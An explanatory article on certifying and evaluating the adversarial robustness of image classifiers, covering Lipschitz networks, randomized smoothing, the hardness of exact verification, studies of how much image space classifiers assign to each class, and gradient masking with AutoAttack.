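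Given K, the calculation takes a single run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Finding K is harder. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and that approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid upper bound on K, but the bound is often too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers has a constant of 2, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times smaller than it would be for K = 1.

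Lipschitz networks solve this by fixing every layer's constant at 1. Their main building block is the orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its L2 length. The layer that outputs a sum and a difference is orthogonal apart from a factor of √2. Twenty such layers stretch every L2 distance by a factor of exactly 1,024, which is also the product of their constants, so the Lipschitz bound is exact. The range method overestimated the same network by a factor of 1,024.

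Until recently, networks built this way were small and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*. Earlier designs rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from other numbers at every training step, whereas LipNeXt rotates the existing matrix slightly, which takes less computation. It also uses no convolutions, the small grids of weights that most image networks slide across a picture. Hu and colleagues prove that such a grid, sliding over one channel of a picture that wraps round at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The grid then only shifts the channel, reversing its sign if the weight is −1. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts, with orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

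On CIFAR-10, without artificial training pictures, a network four times as large raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With artificial pictures, both accuracies rose.

### A vote under random noise

Randomized smoothing works without knowledge of the network's interior. The defender adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on many noisy copies, and answers with the most common label. This vote is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

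Let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy correctly. If p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote stays the same within an L2 radius of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function used earlier. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16, more than twice the usual L2 budget. (With many classes, a sharper formula also uses the probability of the runner-up.)

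The proof assumes the worst network that could produce these votes. Suppose an attacker moves the picture a distance of 0.5, so that the noisy copies spread around a new centre. The defender knows only that the network labelled 99% of the copies around the old centre correctly. Of all the networks that fit this fact, the one that loses the most correct votes has a flat boundary, perpendicular to the move and 1.16 from the original picture. This network still labels Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 91%, of the new copies correctly. Its correct share falls to one half only when the move reaches 1.16.

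This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with μ = 1 − p. A flat boundary is the worst case here, so the guarantee holds for every network, however jagged its boundary. Smoothing is also a kind of Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With σ = 0.5 the Lipschitz constant is 2, and the radius is again 2.33/2 = 1.16.

Training on noise gave little protection by itself, but it is useful here because the method works only if the network can classify noisy pictures. The noise has to be far stronger than the attack. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, more than 160 times the certified radius.

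Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a lower limit from samples. To establish that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, about 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies must get the correct label. Even if all 100,000 do, the lower limit is only 0.99993, which restricts the radius to 3.8σ. A million samples would raise the maximum radius to 4.3σ, a 14% increase for ten times the computation. The splitting method of Webb and colleagues can estimate much rarer errors, but Cohen and colleagues chose not to use it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee.

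### Why smoothing protects less against L∞ changes in large pictures

An L∞ budget of ε allows an L2 distance of up to ε√D, so a defender who wants to cover it with an L2 certificate has to divide the radius by √D. For a radius of 1.16, this gives about 5/255 on CIFAR-10, where √D is 55. On ImageNet, where √D is 388, it gives 0.76/255. Digital pictures change in whole levels, so an L∞ budget below 1/255 contains no picture except the original. (The L2 certificate itself still covers a great many.)

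Cohen and colleagues prove that no analysis of the same votes can guarantee the label beyond R, because for any change longer than R, some network would produce the same votes around the original picture but give a different answer after the change. The corners of an L∞ neighbourhood with ε above R/√D lie outside that radius, so no proof based only on these votes can cover them. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that the 1/√D decline for L∞ budgets also holds for a broad class of other noise distributions.

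The decline occurs if σ and p stay the same as pictures grow, but Cohen and colleagues observe that larger pictures can tolerate stronger noise. If we enlarge a CIFAR-10 photograph to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, a network can average the 49 copies of each value, cutting the noise to a seventh. It can then classify the enlarged picture at σ = 3.5 as well as it classified the original at σ = 0.5. The radius and √D both grow sevenfold, so the L∞ budget stays at 5/255.

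Noise destroys fine detail in real photographs, so they gain less. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 44%, and only 12% of pictures had a certificate at an L2 radius of 3. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. With σ = 0.5, the network could then mislabel no more than about two noisy copies in 10³⁴, which no practical amount of sampling could confirm. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 1.6, where 1 is the full brightness range.

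### Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

The table gives results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt and for BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025. All budgets are L2 distances.

| Classifier | Pictures | L2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
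| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 61.6% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These budgets are small. The largest one for CIFAR-10, 108/255, is an L2 distance of 0.42. At the usual budget of 0.5, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is at most 55.8%. The best adversarially trained classifier keeps 87.28% accuracy under attack at 0.5, so the gap is at least 31 points.

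We can't tell how much of the gap is real, because the two figures come from different networks, one built to be easy to certify and the other to resist attacks. Also, 87.28% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas LipNeXt's robust accuracy is certain to be at least 55.8% at its smaller budget. Brau and colleagues say the gap has narrowed over the past decade. For the L∞ budget of 8/255, it remains very wide if we rely on L2 certificates, because they would need a radius of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR-10 budget in the table.

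Smoothing still does better on ImageNet at larger distances. At an L2 budget of 1, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy in 2019, compared with 22.4% and 41.0% for LipNeXt. But smoothing has to run the network many thousands of times per picture, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. LipNeXt needs only one run, and its guarantee is deterministic.

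### Why exact checking is hard in the worst case

All of these methods except branch-and-bound may fail to certify a picture that has no mislabelled neighbour, and branch-and-bound can take exponentially long. The reason is that deciding whether a ReLU network has an error in a given region is NP-complete, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017). An error is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to confirm.

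We can see why by turning any instance of the problem 3-SAT into a question about a neighbourhood. In 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and have to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all.

1. Give each variable a pixel, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Start from a mid-grey picture with a budget of 0.5, so that every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1.
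2. For each clause, compute ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms), where "not z" counts as 1 − z. For pixels that are all 0 or 1, the result is 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it isn't.
3. For each variable, compute x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive for anything in between.
4. Let the lead of the correct class be the sum of all these results.

The lead is never negative. It is 0, which counts as an error, only if every pixel is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. A program that could always check neighbourhoods quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. (Counting the errors is harder still, as Marzari and colleagues showed.)

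Such a network encodes a logic puzzle in unnaturally exact weights, but verification can remain hard without that exactness. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even after random noise shifts every weight. This result concerns the worst starting network. A trained network may be much easier to verify, and one designed for certification certainly is.

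### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to put a figure on how slow exact checking has to be, because NP-completeness does not determine this. ETH held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, as Lance Fortnow describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to a power proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

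At least two lower bounds for verification lose their support, because both assume ETH. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) ruled out algorithms faster than roughly 2 to the power nᶜ, for a network with n hidden neurons and some fixed c, even if they only approximate the network's robustness. The second bound concerns networks with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons. Such a network divides its input space into up to about n to the power (ℓ − 1)d pieces, on each of which it is linear, and a program can check the pieces one at a time. Froese and colleagues showed that, for a fixed number of layers, d has to appear in the exponent in this way, so no method is fundamentally faster than checking every piece.

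Much of this can also be proved under other assumptions. Froese and colleagues also prove, without relying on ETH, that the problem is W[1]-hard. Under a standard assumption called FPT ≠ W[1], this means that no algorithm can have a running time that is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Their proof turns the search for k mutually connected points in a graph into a verification problem whose number of inputs is proportional to k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a new conjecture, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, that restores the old lower bound for that graph problem. Through the same proof, it should also restore the bound for verification.

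Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It rules out running times such as 2 to the power L⁰·⁹⁹ for formulas of length L. Because the network built from clauses above grows only in proportion to its formula, the hypothesis implies that exact checking of a network of size s cannot always finish within 2 to the power s⁰·⁹⁹ steps. This bound is nearly as strong as the one ETH implied.

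The refutation doesn't make any existing verifier faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The proof of NP-completeness doesn't depend on ETH, so it still holds, and whether P equals NP is still open.

### What a certificate leaves out

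A certificate covers one distance measure and one budget. The certificate in the smoothing example has a radius of 1.16, so it doesn't cover the one-pixel shift described earlier, whose L2 distance of 5.8 is five times as large. A certificate also doesn't prove that the label is right for every neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues' certified MNIST classifier kept its label on digits that people read as a different number.

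Certified accuracy is also an average over test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so a figure of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 may not hold for photographs from another camera or in worse weather. A program can compute a certificate for each new picture, but without the true label, the certificate proves only that the classifier gives the whole neighbourhood one label. This still helps against an attacker. If an altered picture has a certificate for the attacker's full budget, the original lies within that budget and gets the same label, so the attack succeeds only if the classifier would have mislabelled the original anyway.

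With smoothing, some certificates may be false. If each has a 0.1% chance of error, we would expect ten false ones among 10,000.

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A proof that the lead is at least 0.000001 may fail on a machine with larger rounding errors. Lipschitz networks have a similar weakness, because the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 only if the matrices are exactly orthogonal. LipNeXt's fast training updates make the matrices slightly non-orthogonal, so the training program makes them orthogonal again, to within the computer's precision, at the end of each pass through the data.

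Rounding has also caused problems in scoring the verifiers. Earlier editions of the competition accepted adversarial examples slightly outside the permitted neighbourhood, so one tool could correctly prove that no error existed while another received credit for finding one. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every submitted example to lie strictly within the neighbourhood and ran it on one fixed version of the software. If the network's output missed the error condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool got full points, but the example did not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that the verdict can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network when a picture is extremely close to a boundary.

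## Measuring how much of image space a classifier gives to each class

Attacks and certificates examine the neighbourhood of one picture at a time. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli looked at the whole of image space. They argue that classifiers mislabel neighbours because they accept far too many images into each class. If the images that a network confidently labels "cat" are spread through nearly all of image space, then every photograph of a dog or a truck has some of them nearby. Training can change how many images a classifier accepts, but not the number of colour values in a picture, which the theorems about concentration of measure depend on.

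### From confident images to a number of dimensions

The perceptual manifold of a class is the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with high confidence. This set can have any shape and any number of pieces, although "manifold" usually means a smooth surface. Nobody can list every image in it, so Salvatore and colleagues sample from it. For CIFAR-10, they do this as follows.

1. Start from random noise, with each of the 3,072 colour values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
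2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the class's probability with respect to the image.
3. Take a small step along the gradient, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network gives the class a probability of 90%.

This resembles a projected gradient attack with no budget. They collect up to a million samples per class, then estimate in how many directions the samples vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions (perpendicular directions, ordered from the most variation to the least), then

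participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

With three directions of variance 4, this is 12²/48 = 3. With variances of 9, 3 and 0, it is 12²/90 = 1.6, because most of the variation is in one direction. Very small variances hardly affect the result.

The other measure, two nearest neighbours, is local. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-closest sample by the distance to the closest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios should be below 2 to the power 1/d, which is 1.07 for ten dimensions and 1.0002 for 3,000. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios. In a high-dimensional set, even a million samples are too sparse for this, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the estimates as lower bounds on the dimension.

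### Thousands of dimensions instead of ten or twenty

The table gives participation ratios for typical classes. CLIP is an OpenAI network that matches pictures to written descriptions, so each of its classes is a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom".

| Network | Dimensions of image space | The network's confident images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
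| CIFAR-10, most robust | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the difference exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If an image could take just two distinguishable values along each direction, 3,060 dimensions would hold about 10⁹¹⁸ times as many images as ten dimensions. For the most robust network, with 250 dimensions, the factor would be about 10⁷². Almost all the sampled images look like static to a person. The researchers also gave CLIP a meaningless string of letters as a description and found static that CLIP confidently matched to the string.

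Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained them to reduce it. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend. In a CIFAR-10 network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples were unrecognisable. In one with 71% robust accuracy, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples from these classes looked like the animals.

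These few recognisable samples are the most direct evidence that a smaller set is also closer to what people see. But a network's images can have a low dimension without varying in the same ways as photographs. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation and found that even the most robust networks' directions overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than random directions would.

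### The ellipsoid model

To explain why a high dimension should bring mislabelled images close, Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model. They treat a class as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions inside an image space of D dimensions, and place its centre at a random point of the cube of possible images. The expected squared L2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

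where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius, the root mean square of its semi-axes. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Two random points differ by a squared distance of 1/6 per direction on average, and moving within the ellipsoid can't reduce that part. The second term is the remaining distance to the ellipsoid's edge, and is zero if R exceeds √(d/6).

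Suppose the ellipsoid is as wide as uniform noise, which has a variance of 1/12 in every direction, so that R = √(d/12). For a CIFAR-10 class with 3,060 dimensions:

1. The first term is 12/6 = 2.
2. √(3,060/6) is 22.6 and R is 16.0, so the second term is about 44.
3. The expected squared distance is about 46.

The same calculation gives 474 for a class with 250 dimensions and 510 for one with ten, so the model predicts that classes with fewer dimensions are further away. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reach a squared distance of only 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. Even if the class had all 3,072 dimensions, the model would give 44. The model explains the direction of the trend, but not why attacks on ordinary networks succeed within the usual budget.

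Most of that distance comes from placing the ellipsoid's centre at random. If we instead put the centre at mid-grey, the expected average of samples that look like noise, the squared distance for 3,060 dimensions falls to about 1. That is close enough for an attack, but ten such ellipsoids, one for each class, would all overlap around mid-grey, and no image can have a probability of 90% for two classes at once. The real sets must therefore fit around one another in a more complicated way, and the participation ratio gives no information about their shape.

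Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances in real networks by recording how far the search moved from its starting noise. The squared distance was about 600 for the classes with the fewest dimensions and shrank towards zero as the dimension rose. These distances are upper bounds, because the search may not find the nearest confident image. The search also has a harder task than most attacks, which only need to produce some wrong label at any confidence. For example, attacks within a squared distance of 3 succeed on many pictures, even against networks whose confident images are, on average, at a squared distance of hundreds from random noise.

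### Samples that keep the dimension of their starting points

A set of samples that starts as noise may look high-dimensional only because the noise is. If a tiny change to the noise is enough to make a network confidently label it "cat", the finished samples will vary in almost the same ways as the original noise.

The reported figures are what we would expect from noise alone. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a limited number of samples makes the participation ratio too low. If the samples include every colour value, then approximately

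1/measured value = 1/number of samples + 1/true value

For a million images of pure noise, this gives a measured value of about 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and 130,800 on ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for ordinary networks. They acknowledge that they had too few samples on ImageNet and call their figure a lower bound, but correcting for the shortage would only bring the result closer to the full dimension of the noise.

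Starting from photographs would give a very different result. If an attacker altered photographs of dogs by at most eight levels per colour value until an ordinary network confidently labelled them "cat", the altered pictures would belong to the network's perceptual manifold for cats. But they would be so close to the originals that their participation ratio would be about 10, the same as for the photographs. Neither starting point samples the whole manifold fairly.

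This also makes the link between dimension and distance less surprising, because if the search barely moves the noise, the distance is small and the dimension necessarily stays high. It is still a real finding that, for every class, ordinary networks have confidently classified images so close to random noise. Salvatore and colleagues also checked whether distances from noise are a good guide to distances from photographs. For the class "truck", they repeated the search from photographs of other classes. Across networks, the two distances were strongly correlated, and the distance from photographs was slightly smaller. This is good evidence that noise is a suitable starting point for measuring distances, but it does not show the same for dimensions.

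An older method gives better evidence for the high dimensions. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, started from a training photograph of one class and searched for an image the network would assign to another, moving only along combinations of d randomly chosen directions. In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane almost always meet because their dimensions add up to three, whereas two lines usually miss each other. By the same reasoning, if a search needs d directions to reach a class reliably, the class has about 3,072 − d dimensions. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, this estimate was above 3,000 for every class, and the choice of starting images made no difference.

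However, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional classes were more accurate and more robust to random noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which learned nothing useful about new photographs, had lower-dimensional classes. Combining several networks was the only method they tried that improved accuracy while lowering the dimension.

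This doesn't contradict the 2026 results, because the earlier comparisons used a different measure of dimension and covered noise and corruption, not deliberate attacks. But it means that a defender can't treat low dimension as a goal in itself, since the network with shuffled labels had lower-dimensional classes and was useless.

### Dimension and volume

The word "exponential" in "exponential misalignment" relies on inferring volume from dimension, and that inference isn't reliable. Halving the spread of any set of images in every direction shrinks its volume by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, but the participation ratio stays the same because it depends only on the relative sizes of the variances. A set could also have a high dimension and very little volume if it consisted of thin threads running through the whole space.

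In the strict mathematical sense, the dimension is the same for robust and ordinary networks. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if it gives one image a probability of 95%, it gives every sufficiently close image more than 90%. The set therefore contains a small ball with all 3,072 dimensions. The same would be true of a perfectly robust network, since it should accept every neighbour of a clear photograph.

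The same is true of people, which makes the comparison with photographs uneven. Salvatore and colleagues sample from all the images that a network accepts, but for people they use only photographs. People would also accept photographs with faint noise, unusual colours or low contrast. Suppose the photographs of a class vary equally in ten directions, with a variance of 20 in each. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every colour value raises the participation ratio only from 10 to 26, but halving the photographs' contrast before adding the noise raises it to about 115. People could probably still recognise many of these pictures. A ratio of 115 is within the range of 80 to 140 found for deer, dogs and horses in the network with a robust accuracy of 71%. The gap between people and the most robust networks may therefore be much smaller than the difference between 10 and 250. The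 local measure would be affected even more, because Chun and colleagues note that such measures are often highly sensitive to noise.

Researchers can estimate volume more directly, at least for small networks. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) did so for a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s by computing a single score. The method, adapted from physics, tallies the scores it has visited and steers towards those visited least, so it also reaches scores that random images almost never produce. Real test digits scored between about −20 and 12, but the vast majority of possible images scored around −55. Images with a score of −20 were rarer than those by a factor of about e²⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁶⁹.

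These estimates are rough. For a score of 18, Liu and colleagues give a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰, which is more than the number of possible images of that size (256⁷⁸⁴, or about e⁴³⁴⁷). But the main finding doesn't depend on that figure. The network assigns nearly all of image space to one side, and none of the hundreds of sampled images that the researchers inspected looked like a digit. Two classes can thus have hugely unequal shares of image space, which their dimensions alone wouldn't show. Nobody has made the same measurement for the ten classes of a robust CIFAR-10 network, which would test more directly whether robustness comes with smaller classes.

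### The confidence threshold and the direction of cause

Salvatore and colleagues note that robust ImageNet networks typically give the photographs they label correctly a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 85% or more. The 90% threshold therefore covers many ordinary photographs for standard networks, but only unusually clear cases for robust ones.

Confidence can also change without the labels changing. Suppose a network with ten classes gives "cat" a probability of 65% and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Doubling all of its scores raises the probability of "cat" to 97%. Every image keeps its label, so the robust accuracy is the same, but many more images now pass the threshold and the search for them ends sooner. Part of the fall in dimension across the 18 networks could therefore occur because robust networks are less confident in general.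 A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold so that the same share of its correctly labelled photographs passed.

This objection weakens the evidence for the trend more than the evidence that robust networks still accept too many images. Lowering a robust network's threshold can only add images to its set, so a high threshold, if anything, understates how much the network accepts. The high threshold may also have made sampling harder. The search failed completely on dogs for one of the most robust networks and on horses for another.

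Even if the trend is real, it doesn't establish that a high dimension causes the errors. The 18 networks also differ in size, design, training data and training method. Adversarial training pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training photographs, which could reduce both the errors and the dimension without either causing the other. Salvatore and colleagues regard the dimension as the fundamental cause. They argue that if networks were vulnerable only because they rely on faint but predictive patterns, making them robust would give no reason for the whole set of images they classify confidently to shrink. That is a reasonable argument against one rival account, but ignoring faint patterns might also make it harder to get a confident classification from noise. A better test would be to train networks to reduce the dimension directly, without using adversarial examples, and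 then attack them.

### Images made to divide robust classifiers

Most of the images in this work look like static, which has no correct label. A person who sees static labelled "cat" can tell that something is wrong, but not where the network's boundary between cats and dogs should be. The November 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues avoids this problem by using images that contain object-like shapes, which people label fairly consistently.

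The study used four robust ImageNet classifiers and eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships. For each search, the researchers assigned different classes to two of the classifiers, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. They then looked for an image that each classifier would confidently put in its assigned class.

1. A program proposes 22 lists of 130 numbers each. Of these numbers, 128 control the details of a picture, and two control how the classes are mixed.
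2. BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet photographs, turns each list into a picture.
3. Both classifiers label every picture. The best pictures are those for which the two assigned classes have the highest probabilities.
4. The program proposes new lists similar to the best ones, and repeats the process for up to 500 rounds.

The search needs no gradients, so hiding a classifier's gradients gives it no advantage. The search produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Ten people judged each image by choosing between the two assigned classes and reporting how sure they were.

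Each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time on the images made with it, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers did no better on easy images. When all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, and the majority view of other participants matched them about 93% of the time.

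The design forces the four classifiers to average 50%, but individual classifiers can score higher or lower, as Reznik and colleagues showed with a simulation. They replaced the human answers with simulated ones based on a single classifier's preferences, with as much disagreement between simulated people as between real ones. That classifier then scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. If any of the four had drawn its category boundaries roughly where people do, it would also have scored well above 50%.

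The four classifiers matched people more often on images they had not been used to make. Each matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made with the other three, and the 17 other robust classifiers did so 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to the classifier used in the search, as with adversarial examples. Even so, the 17 classifiers agreed with people 14 percentage points less often, on average, than people agreed with one another, and the classifiers agreed with each other no more often than with people.

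We don't know how people would do if someone could search in the same way for images that mislead one particular person. This is another reason to compare people with the 17 classifiers instead of the four. The forced choice is another limitation, because some images are ambiguous and participants couldn't answer "neither".

The study shows that a network can keep its labels stable near photographs and still have the boundaries between its categories in the wrong places elsewhere. Adversarial training teaches a network to give each photograph's neighbours the same label, but doesn't directly train it on images further away. The errors also don't require an enormous class full of noise, because the classifiers' labels differed from people's even among images produced by BigGAN, which are controlled here by 130 numbers and make up only a small part of image space.

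The study also raises a problem for the idea that lower-dimensional classes bring networks closer to human perception. Salvatore and colleagues found that the dimension falls as robust accuracy rises among robust ImageNet networks. If the idea is right, the more robust of the 17 classifiers should agree with people more often, but Reznik and colleagues found no significant link. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the sample is small and the classifiers' robust accuracies range only from about 39% to 61%. As a possible remedy, Reznik and colleagues suggest classifiers that learn what the images of each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers predicted people's choices better than ordinary ones did in earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody has yet tested whether they also improve the boundaries between categories on ImageNet.

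## Testing a claim that a defence covers every neighbour

Most published defences come without a certificate, so the evidence for them is that attacks found few mislabelled neighbours. Many promising defences have turned out only to make mislabelled neighbours harder for those attacks to find.

### How a defence can hide its errors

Most strong attacks follow the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before an ordinary network sees the picture. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so do 99 and 101. A tiny change has no effect on the scores, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But the rounding doesn't correct the network's errors, and larger changes can still affect its input. If an attacker raises the value from 100 to 105, it rounds to 112, so a change of five levels moves the network's input by 16.

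This is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction of attack but leaves mislabelled neighbours in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this. Some defences contain a step, like the rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others randomly alter the picture or the network on every run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Others pass the picture through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows extremely large.

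None of these obstacles protects the picture. An attacker can estimate the gradient as if the rounding were absent, because a rounded picture is nearly the same as the original, or can average the gradient over many random runs. Athalye and colleagues used such methods on nine defences from a 2018 conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute the claims made for them.

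Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, at a budget just under 8/255. Yet in their own tests, adversarial examples made for a different network had reduced its accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without access can, so the better-informed attack should have been at least as strong. Athalye and colleagues designed an attack that reduced the accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

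This anomaly is one of their five warning signs of gradient masking:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than an attack that takes many.
- An attack without access to the network succeeds more often than an attack with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures, although it could simply turn the picture into something else.
- Random sampling finds errors where a gradient search finds none.
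- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Masking can also arise by accident. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established robust training method, masks gradients at some settings.

### AutoAttack and what it leaves out

Even without masking, projected gradient descent can make a defence look more robust than it is if the tester chooses a poor step size or loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, to remove such choices.

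1. APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and returns to the best picture so far.
2. APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

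The second loss is needed because large scores alone can mask the gradient of the usual loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same, but it brings the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The DLR loss instead divides the correct class's lead over the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then reverses the sign so that a higher loss is worse for the network. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if the scores are 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000.

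The table shows robust accuracies for four of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested, at budgets of about 8/255.

| Defence | Developers' figure | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| B | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| C | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
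| D | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

Defence A is an adversarially trained network, and the four attacks give similar results on it. A tester who used only APGD-CE would have reported 89% for defence D, but two of the other attacks find an error for every picture. The attack that ignores gradients is the strongest of the four against defence C, which is a sign of masking. The last column can be lower than any of the others because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

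Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks that give the same answer on every run. For all but one, the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

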